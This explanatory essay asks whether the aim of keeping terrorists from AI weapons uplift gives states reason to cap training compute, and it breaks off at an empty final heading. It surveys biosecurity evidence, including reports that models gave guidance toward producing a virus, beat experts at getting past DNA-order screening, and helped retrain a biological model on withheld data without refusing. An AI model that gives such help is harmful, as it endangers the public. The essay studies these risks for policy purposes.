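# Why terrorist weapons uplift gives states weak reason to cap training compute

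## What is a training-compute cap, and what does the argument about terrorist weapons claim?

A training-compute cap is an agreed upper limit on the computation anyone may use to train a single AI model. Researchers have mostly proposed such caps as the core of an international treaty, since a country that restricted only its own developers would risk falling behind its rivals. Miotti (2023) published an early draft in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. The draft's main provision would ban developing AI systems above an agreed computational threshold. No such treaty is in force.

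One reason advocates give for a cap is that advanced models could help terrorists make biological, chemical or other weapons. One counterargument is that this reason is weak: rival governments want to keep such help from terrorists, but they can do so by controlling who uses AI models and how, without limiting what they themselves train. This counterargument is weakest for models that developers publish for anyone to download.

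### Training compute and why it is a target

An AI model consists largely of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training exposes the model to data and repeatedly adjusts those numbers to improve its outputs. Training compute is the total arithmetic this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, distinguish this total from a chip's speed, which engineers state in FLOP per second. Their example is the A100, an Nvidia AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week (604,800 seconds). Multiplying by the number of chips gives the compute of the whole run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, equivalent to roughly 110,000 A100s running for a week at full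 speed, which chips do not reach in practice. The largest run on Epoch AI's public record, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020.

Training compute appeals to regulators because a developer can estimate it before training begins. Heim and Koessler point out that an outside party, such as the cloud company renting out the chips, can also verify it without learning the developer's trade secrets. Compute also tracks capability. As it grows, a model's prediction error falls in a regular way that researchers describe with "scaling laws", and lower error tends to come with greater ability. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that chips are physical goods that officials can count and track, and that their supply chain has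 a few bottlenecks.

The correlation is loose, however. Heim and Koessler call compute an imperfect proxy for risk, and they note that improvements made after the main training run can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, adds that a model can gain capability without further training, for instance by reasoning for longer or using software tools. Heim and Koessler therefore want compute thresholds to serve as a first filter to pick out models for closer testing. Governments have used thresholds in roughly that way. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and puts extra duties on its developer. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP.

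A cap uses the same measurement to forbid the training outright. Accurate measurement therefore matters more, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that none of the EU, the US or the UK has set up an independent technical means of checking the compute that developers report. Rival states would be unlikely to accept each other's word, so the treaty proposals consist largely of verification measures. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals and sorted their measures by task: preventing the use of monitored chips to break the rules, tracking new chips as factories make them, and finding hidden chips.

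### One proposal in detail

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a full treaty text with commentary. It defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and its limits depend on the size of the training run.

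| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer reports the run in advance, opens its code and data to review, uses only approved methods and waits for written approval from US and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from special exemptions for uses such as medical technology |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

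Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit training compute instead. They set the ban slightly below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4 used about 20 times as much compute as the limit allows, and Grok 4 about 500 times as much. The limit is low because it is uncertain where danger begins, and to leave a margin for algorithmic progress, which lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. Even so, Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects models to keep improving under a cap through better data and algorithms, and how long a fixed limit would remain effective is a separate problem. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is an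 arms control precedent for limits below the current maximum, since it obliged the naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships.

The separate limit of 10²³ FLOP deals with existing models. The drafters count 50 to 100 models that had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many of them with openly released weights. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can now stop people from using those models, but they think monitors could still prevent large modifications, because those take a lot of computation.

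To make the limits enforceable, governments would have to place every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a later Nvidia chip, in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The drafters calculate that these chips would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster could reach the monitored range but would be poorly suited to a banned run. The parties would also track newly made chips and restrict research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such a cap would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, risk exposing sensitive information to inspectors, and burden industry.

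Scher and colleagues write that a halt is "primarily motivated by concerns about misalignment and AI takeover", the fear that AI systems with goals of their own will disempower or kill humanity. They list misuse by malicious actors, including the development of novel biological weapons, among several further reasons, along with war, mass unemployment and extreme concentrations of power. Finke similarly names engineered pandemics as one of the risks that signatories might want to reduce. Scher and colleagues add that governments may support a halt even if misalignment does not worry them. On this view, a government that doubts the takeover scenario might still sign to keep weapons from terrorists, and the strength of the terrorism reason matters most for such a government.

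### From the training run to the user

Governments and companies can intervene at several points between a training run and an attack. A compute cap takes effect at the start. It is an upstream limit, meaning a restriction that applies before a model reaches users. Limits on training data and on release are also upstream limits.

If the training goes ahead, the developer ends up with a file of weights. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the file size at about one terabyte for the top openly available models, which would fit on a portable drive. Access controls apply from this point. They include security against theft of the weights and rules on who may use the model, such as identity checks and programmes that reserve sensitive capabilities for vetted users.

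Deployment means putting the model to use. With a closed model, users send requests to a service that the developer or a licensed host runs, and never receive the weights. The company's deployment safeguards can include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and watching accounts for suspicious patterns. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download them, run them on their own machines and alter them by fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of data. The developer's filters and account monitoring do not apply to these private copies.

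Someone who gets dangerous advice still needs materials, equipment and skill to build a weapon. Existing controls on dangerous materials apply wherever the advice came from.

Barnett, who is also one of Scher's co-authors, writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a cluster of only a few can run it afterwards. So governments can find the few sites capable of such training much more easily than the many places where someone could run a copied model.

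### The argument in four steps

Weapons uplift is how much an AI system adds to a person's or group's ability to make or use a weapon. A model that only repeats what a group could easily look up gives that group no uplift. A non-state actor is a person or group not acting under the lawful authority of a state. The non-state actors relevant here are mostly terrorist groups and lone attackers.

1. States want to prevent weapons uplift to terrorists.
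2. The harm requires a terrorist to gain use of a model, and training a model does not by itself give a terrorist that use.
3. States can control use at a lower cost to themselves than a cap would impose.
4. So the interest in preventing terrorist uplift, taken alone, gives states only weak reason to accept a cap.

The claim about what states want (step 1) is empirical, so what governments say and do can support it or count against it. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) reports some evidence for this claim. In May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington and Beijing would establish a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. The protocol he described would control who obtains the models. How much uplift those models give is a separate empirical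 question, and the answer affects how much the shared interest matters.

Step 2, that a terrorist must gain use of a model, is partly true by definition, because uplift comes from using an AI system. Whether a model stays where its developer put it is an empirical question. Barnett gives reasons to doubt that it will: ordinary training spreads many copies of the weights across different chips, thieves may extract them, and no state can yet prove to another that it has deleted every copy. A stolen model could reach a terrorist even if no company ever offered it to the public, so this step is only as reliable as the developer's security.

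The argument depends mostly on step 3, the empirical claim that controlling use is less burdensome for states than capping training compute. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several developers released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards, after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Those companies evidently found the burden of safeguards acceptable, though this doesn't show that the safeguards work. Ansari examined twenty mechanisms for governing models at the point of use and found that major providers already run the technical basis for fifteen of them commercially. That readiness holds against users of low to medium capability when the company running the model cooperates, but not when a capable state bent on evasion runs the model instead. A terrorist trying to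 misuse a commercial service is closer to the first case, since the company has strong reason to keep such a customer out.

Barnett reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that it would be "far less costly to avoid training dangerous models at all" than to contain them afterwards. By containment, Barnett means stopping everyone from running a dangerous model, including its developer and rival governments, and authorities would have to monitor even small clusters of chips to do that. The argument about terrorists requires much less containment, because a state willing to let its own companies run the model only has to keep the weights secure and dangerous customers out.

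The conclusion (step 4) is a judgement that also relies on the principle that a burdensome measure deserves credit only for preventing harm that less burdensome measures would leave in place. Let *R* be the expected harm from terrorist uplift with no controls, and *r* the expected harm that remains once states have applied controls on use. However large *R* is, the interest in preventing terrorist uplift justifies the burdens of a cap only up to the value of removing *r*. This still gives states some reason to cap, because safeguards sometimes fail and thieves sometimes succeed, so *r* is above zero. A state that already leans towards a cap on other grounds can properly count the reduction in *r* in the cap's favour.

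The argument does not apply to dangers that arise as soon as a developer has trained a model, such as loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction. That harm can begin without any outsider gaining access to the model, so step 2 fails and states have much stronger reason to limit training.

If a model's weights are published, step 2 still holds but step 3 becomes doubtful. Anyone can then use the model, and according to Ansari, fine-tuning removes its built-in safeguards, leaving only those that an outside platform applies. Barnett judges that preventing the model's use could become effectively impossible if it can run on a cluster too small to monitor. *r* then rises towards *R*, and governments must either control the materials a weapon requires or set limits that apply before release. A cap on training compute is only one such limit.

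## How much do AI systems help non-state groups make weapons?

AI systems clearly help people find and apply the science relevant to weapons, and leading models outscore most experts on tests of specialised biological knowledge. The evidence that AI systems help untrained people with laboratory work is much weaker, and the main trial used models from mid-2025. The amount of help affects *R*, the expected harm from terrorist uplift if states applied no controls. If *R* is small, terrorist uplift gives states little reason to accept a cap on training compute or any other burdensome measure.

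### Where weapons efforts fail

A group that wants a weapon has to plan the work, acquire materials and equipment, do the laboratory work, produce enough of the substance and deliver it to its victims. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) divides a biological effort into similar stages, from gathering information to a possible release. Failure at any stage can end the effort, so help with one stage matters only if the group can manage the others.

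Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement whose leader predicted an apocalyptic war, is the best-known group to have tried to make both biological and chemical weapons. It had about 10,000 followers in Japan, its own laboratories, and assets that most estimates put in the hundreds of millions of dollars. A former graduate student in virology ran its biological work, and a chemist with a master's degree ran its chemical work.

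Aum's biological programme failed. In the early 1990s members tried several times to spread biological agents in and around Tokyo, with no known deaths. They apparently never produced an effective toxin, and the anthrax bacteria they released in 1993 were a harmless strain. The chemical programme was more successful. Members made sarin, a nerve agent, and killed people with it in the city of Matsumoto in 1994. In March 1995 they released it on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. But that sarin was impure and the delivery crude, and the plant Aum built to make sarin by the tonne never worked as planned.

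Aum Shinrikyo's failure to make a working biological weapon can support opposite conclusions about AI. The cult had money, time and trained staff, and these were not enough, so the barriers are high. But some of its failures look like mistakes that a competent adviser would have caught, and a capable model might now give that advice.

Al-Qaeda began work on anthrax in Afghanistan before 2001 but apparently never obtained a dangerous strain. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 came from a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who already had the skill and the material.

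### Why most of the research concerns biology

Aum killed people with chemical weapons, but most studies of AI uplift concern biological ones. One reason is that a contagious agent multiplies in the people it infects, so a small release could start an epidemic, while a chemical weapon harms only the people the attackers' own supply reaches. Another is that lack of knowledge is a larger part of the barrier to making biological weapons. Chan and colleagues note that weapons work and ordinary biological research use many of the same materials and technologies, which makes misuse hard to spot.

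The main barrier to making a nuclear weapon is getting highly enriched uranium or plutonium. States make these materials in large, guarded facilities, and no advice from a model can substitute for them. A radiological weapon, which scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, takes less expertise, so a model has less to add. Attackers would still need a strong radioactive source, and the attack would probably cause more disruption than death.

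Chemical uplift is more plausible. Chan and colleagues describe how researchers used a drug-discovery model to list tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules within hours. But a group would still have to produce and deliver a chemical to use it as a weapon, and those steps were Aum's main difficulties with chemical weapons. Trial evidence is also lacking. Active Site, the research nonprofit behind the main biology trial, names chemical synthesis among the skills future trials could cover.

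### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. For example, an experienced lab worker can see that a dish of cells looks unhealthy without being able to list every sign. If weapons work depends heavily on such skill, written advice will help an untrained person much less than a model's test scores suggest.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, think that people overrate this barrier. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, they point out that tacit knowledge includes both easy and hard skills. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs weeks to months to learn to run a whole procedure correctly, and years to learn to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented. They argue that the simplest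 routes to misuse require only the easier skills. As evidence that ordinary people can learn those, they cite hobbyists who work at home and the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that US institutions awarded in 2022. Most of those graduates had teachers and working laboratories, though, which a lone attacker may not have.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper from the research institute RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) go further and argue that models from 2024 had already raised the danger. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They also questioned Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and report that the models gave accurate guidance for a procedure that produces a live virus. They conclude that such models can already guide a motivated user towards a biological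 weapon.

The dialogues are good evidence of what the models could explain, but they don't show whether a novice could have carried out the instructions. If Brent and McKelvey are right, the finding also weakens the case for a cap in one respect. The models they tested are already available, and Meta has published the weights of one of them, Llama 3.1, so a cap agreed now could prevent only the additional help later models would give.

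### Tests on paper and on computers

Early studies found little uplift. Chan and colleagues cite an OpenAI evaluation where access to GPT-4 gave the 100 participants at most a mild, statistically non-significant gain over the internet alone. In a RAND exercise from the same period, teams with and without a language model wrote attack plans of similar viability.

Scores have since risen sharply. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of specialised questions about troubleshooting laboratory procedures. The best-scoring model answered 43.8% correctly, compared with 22.1% for virologists answering in their own areas of expertise. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3, a model from early 2025, outperformed 94% of the experts.

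These figures describe a model working alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) measures how much language models help novices. Across eight sets of computer-based tasks, access to the models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly a fourfold increase in the odds of a correct answer. The exception was a virology test with long written answers, on which novices with and without access scored about the same.

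Newer tests evaluate agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on three tasks: designing pieces of DNA, programming a laboratory robot, and getting past the safety checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Human experts spent 175 hours on the same tasks, and every model beat the median expert on all three.

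The comparison probably overstates how well the models perform relative to experts. Only 9 to 13 experts attempted each task, they had at most five hours for it, and they needed programming skill as well as biology. The experts' average scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.33 out of 1. The models did worst on the safety-check task, for which no published method exists. But Liu and colleagues also ran a physical test in which an OpenAI model wrote the instructions for a laboratory robot and a person passed error messages back to the model. The robot assembled the DNA correctly in all three attempts. Such automation could eventually replace some of the manual skill that a novice lacks.

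### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on hands-on work comes from a randomised trial that Active Site ran between June and August 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

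Participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals but no instructions, so they had to work out which procedures and materials to use. Staff then assessed the samples without knowing which group each came from.

The five tasks represented the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a virus that cannot replicate by itself. The main outcome was success at all three core tasks, which 4 of the 77 AI users achieved (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 others (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be chance. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the rate for each task:

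| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants. Among the 128 who attended nearly every session, AI users had a significantly higher success rate at growing cells (80% against 63%) and finished that task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, they pooled the data in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes some reduction in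 the chance of success as well as a substantial increase.

The trial was too small to rule out a large effect on the full sequence. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The trial was also easier than a real weapons effort in some ways, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and tested each task separately. But participants had only eight weeks and could not study outside the sessions, while a determined attacker could take much longer. In an account published by METR, one of the trial's authors says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate real-world effects.

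The trial's result still differed from what specialists had expected. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the outcome: 30 forecasters with strong records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median prediction was that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were furthest from the result, with medians of 30% and 40%.

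Parry and colleagues also asked respondents to estimate the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the trial's result. When they imagined a later trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, their median was 0.7%. So in their judgement, a fivefold gain in laboratory success would roughly double the risk from the initial 0.3%, presumably because an attacker must also succeed at many other steps.

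### Why test scores and laboratory results diverge

Experts write most test questions in precise technical language for the model to answer. A novice in a laboratory first has to notice that something is wrong, then describe the problem to the model and judge whether its answer makes sense. Hong and colleagues found that AI users thought the models were less useful in the eighth week than in the second. Two in five of these users never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, which fits the idea that people learn manual skills best by watching.

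Tests also tend to measure one step at a time, while making a weapon requires completing several in sequence. The chance of finishing is the product of the chances of completing each step, given success at the earlier ones. A gain in growing cells therefore did little to raise the share of participants who finished all three tasks, because fewer than one in five could assemble the DNA or produce the virus. If success at each task had been independent, the rates in the table imply that about 2% of AI users and 1% of the others would have finished all three. The actual rates were several times higher, which suggests that a few able people succeeded at everything.

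Wrong advice from the models also explains part of the gap. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), published in November 2026 by researchers from SecureBio and RAND, reanalyzes the trial's transcripts and laboratory notebooks. It looks at the DNA assembly task, which begins with choosing materials, a step people can do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 AI users as requesting the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which made manual skill look like the main obstacle. But many had requested both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right materials and a workable method in their last attempt. If those 29 are the proper comparison, the success rate for the manual part could be as high as 41%.

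This matters for the forecast because better models can correct bad advice but cannot directly supply manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, and they expect a new trial could find greater uplift. Active Site intends to repeat its study but has not published a trial with newer models.

AI systems are still weak at giving practical advice. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 149 tasks built from changes that working scientists had made to published laboratory procedures. The best model, Claude Opus 5, earned 59.2% of the available marks, and the others earned between 34% and 47%.

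### Novices are not the only concern

The trial's participants had almost no experience, but Aum's weapons staff had scientific training. Chan and colleagues expect AI's value to depend on the user. A lone attacker gains information and help with problems but still has to do the physical work. An organised group can pool skills and equipment to turn the same information into practical results. People with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask better questions and notice more errors.

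This expectation rests on reasoning, and trials have barely tested it. According to METR's account, studies of expert teams will be much harder to run, since experts are hard to recruit and success at novel research is hard to define. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, the company said in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists who were using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development, though their use of the models does not establish how much the models helped them.

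### What developers conclude about their own models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could in effect replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons.

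In its July 2026 system card, Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as having reached the lower threshold, which covers non-novel weapons. The company reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 and judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the higher threshold. In November 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, an independent commentary, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

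These determinations, which trigger extra protections, are a company's judgements about its own products, and the company can change the standards it applies. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for novel weapons.

The lower determination and the result of the laboratory trial can both be right, though they seem to conflict. Anthropic is assessing newer models and considering a user with some technical background. Its standard is meaningful help, which a model could give without making a complete beginner likely to finish. Anthropic also judged that the earlier Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, even though it placed that model below the higher threshold.

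### Coding agents and biological AI models

Biological AI models are trained on data such as DNA or protein sequences, and scientists use them to predict how a molecule will behave or to design a new one. Researchers used to think that language models would help novices reach existing knowledge, while biological models would help experts design novel weapons more dangerous than anything found in nature. Using a biological model well took skill in both biology and programming.

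Coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision, are reducing that requirement. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, describes agents that can operate biological models, alter them and help build new ones. In its case study, an AI engineer with no background in biology used Anthropic's Claude Code to retrain a published biological model on data that the model's developers had left out for safety. The work took a weekend and cost about $760, and the agent never refused.

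The retrained model improved on the data used to retrain it, but its improvement on fresh data was not statistically significant. The engineer also used training code that other researchers had published. Righetti and colleagues think the altered model adds little risk because better public models already exist, but they are concerned that developers have relied on such changes being difficult.

Designing a dangerous agent from start to finish remains well beyond what AI has been shown to do. Chan and colleagues report that no published study has shown AI designing a novel human pathogen that laboratory work then confirmed. A lack of data may limit such design more than a lack of computing power. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, cost about $1 million to train in 2021 and could cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. The protein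 database it was trained on cost about $12 billion and took decades to build. They consider it uncertain whether dangerous capabilities would need new data on that scale. Where existing data is enough, a cap on very large training runs would not cover a model this cheap to train.

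## Do rival states share an interest in keeping weapons uplift from terrorists?

The United States and China both have good reason to keep weapons uplift from terrorists, and both have said they want to. In 2026 they agreed to discuss AI risks and to warn each other of serious incidents, but they announced no limit on training. Their common interest is clearest for contagious biological weapons. It is weaker where an attack would hurt only one of them, and their suspicion of each other limits their cooperation.

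### Why neither rival gains from an attack

An engineered disease could spread across borders, whichever country the attackers meant to hurt. COVID-19 first appeared in Wuhan in late 2019 and went on to kill more than a million people in the United States. The AI model that helped the attackers could also come from either the United States or China, as *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) points out about models built in San Francisco and Shenzhen.

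Al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States on 11 September 2001, and in 2014 terrorists with knives killed 31 people at a railway station in Kunming, China. Neither government can assume that the next group with a weapon would attack the other country instead.

Much of the competition over AI is about relative advantage. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes President Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins." A terrorist attack on one rival might give the other a relative advantage, but the state that gained would have no control over the damage and could easily be blamed for it. Kyle Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, warns that attackers could make an attack on one country look as if it came from the other. Chan's essay is part of a collection by participants in an unofficial US-China dialogue that the Brookings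 Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019.

The shared interest is less direct for weapons that do not spread from person to person. Sarin released in one country's subway would not harm the rival country's population. The rival would still have to worry about economic disruption, false accusations and a later attack at home, but these are weaker motives than the prospect of an epidemic that spreads to both countries.

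### Security at the weakest link

A public good is something that benefits everyone and that nobody can easily be excluded from, such as protection from an epidemic. In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that individual efforts can combine into a public good in different ways. He imagined a low-lying island where each resident builds a sea wall along one stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest section of wall, so that section determines how safe everyone is.

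If *xᵢ* is the effort that state *i* makes, the main cases are:

| Case | Protection everyone receives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Summation | *x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ* | Cutting greenhouse gas emissions |
| Weakest link | The smallest *xᵢ* | A sea wall built in sections |
| Best shot | The largest *xᵢ* | Discovering a vaccine |

The incentives also differ. A state can leave emissions cuts to others and still get most of the benefit. In the weakest-link case, a state that does less than the others lowers its own protection along with theirs. But no state gains by doing more than the least it expects from any other state, because the extra effort costs money and adds no protection.

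Suppose one state wants both to make an effort of 8, while the other, which cares less or faces higher costs, wants both to stop at 5. Any common level from 0 to 5 is stable, meaning that neither state would gain by changing its own effort alone. They could settle at 2 because each expects 2 from the other. They can reach 5 only if each expects 5 from the other, and can go higher only if the first state pays some of the second's costs.

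John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil tested a game of this kind in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990). Players chose an effort level over several rounds, and their pay depended on their own choice and the lowest choice in the group. In groups of about 15, the lowest choice soon fell to the minimum allowed. When the same two people played together repeatedly, most pairs reached the highest level. The result for pairs is mildly encouraging for a problem with two dominant AI powers. However, the players were students playing for small sums, and each government needs the cooperation of many companies.

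Walter Enders and Todd Sandler apply the weakest-link idea to counterterrorism in *The Political Economy of Terrorism* (2006). For example, a bomb that gets through security at a careless airport can destroy a plane full of passengers from careful ones. They also describe how terrorists change their methods when one target becomes harder to attack. After US airports introduced metal detectors in 1973, hijackings fell, but other kinds of hostage-taking increased.

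### Safety arbitrage

Kyle Chan expects similar behaviour from people who want to misuse AI. Under "safety arbitrage", they would seek out and use the least restricted model in either country. Switching models is much easier than switching airports, because a user can send the same request to several services in an afternoon and keep the most useful answer.

A poorly guarded model matters only if it is also capable. Suppose a leading model could give an attacker 10 units of help and its safeguards block 95% of that, leaving 0.5. A rival country's model could give only 6 units, but its safeguards block half, leaving 3. The attacker is better off with the weaker model. If the leading model's developer raises its blocking rate to 99%, the help available from that model falls to 0.1, but the attacker can still get 3 from the rival's. If the rival's model could give only 0.4 units even without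 safeguards, guarding it poorly would make little difference.

The weakest link is therefore the least protected model among those able to give serious help. Kyle Chan notes that American and Chinese companies develop most of the world's top models, so cooperation between the two countries would cover most of the leading systems. Zheng Lefeng, a Chinese contributor to the same collection, doubts that this would be enough. Zheng argues that AI spreads faster than earlier strategic technologies and that attackers would move to whichever systems were least regulated, which Zheng calls "security arbitrage". Zheng values an agreement between Washington and Beijing mainly as the start of a wider one.

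Chan proposes three forms of cooperation, all concerning the use of models: common guidelines for the safeguards on deployed models, shared information about people who have tried to misuse them, and emergency communication channels. The weakest-link account explains why states need to coordinate, but it doesn't by itself favour these measures over a cap on training compute. A cap would have the same weakness, because a capable state that stayed outside the agreement could keep producing the models that attackers want.

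### The Beijing summit and the proposed protocol

The US and China were reportedly considering talks on AI risk before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. According to Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders’ summit*, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the talks might cover non-state actors' misuse of powerful open-source tools.

On 14 May, during the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced in an interview a protocol on keeping advanced models from non-state actors (CNBC, 2026). He described it as a matter of "best practices" and said that "what we don't want to do is stifle innovation." He wanted the most innovation compatible with the highest level of safety. He called it "of the utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead in AI, and said the Chinese were willing to have such full discussions only because the Americans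 were ahead.

The interview is good evidence that Washington wants to keep capable models from terrorists, but weaker evidence that it is concerned about biological or chemical weapons, which Bessent did not mention. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026), a Reuters report, connects the talks to Anthropic's Mythos model, which had exposed serious flaws in widely used software. Officials feared that criminals or terrorists would use the model to disrupt markets and the financial system.

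China confirmed the talks a few days later but did not describe a protocol. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said at a briefing on 19 May that the two leaders had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The previous official dialogue took place in Geneva in May 2024 (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*).

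### The September agreement

US proposals for the next round of talks also did not address training. Reuters reported that the US would ask AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information that could stop AI-linked cyberattacks from spreading, according to The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*. The report relied on anonymous sources.

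Xi Jinping met Trump at the White House on 24 September. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi proposed that the countries continue their dialogue and "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", and said that AI must remain under human control.

The AI terms that the United States and China formally agreed to were modest, and they mention neither terrorists nor the protocol that Bessent had described in May. The White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, and a channel for communicating about incidents in its fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency, announced the same two measures in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI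 dialogue* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

The incident channel resembles Chan's proposal for emergency communication, and it could help with an attack whose origin is disguised. It would help less with prevention, since governments would typically use it after something had gone wrong.

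### Bessent's November speech and the Shenzhen meeting

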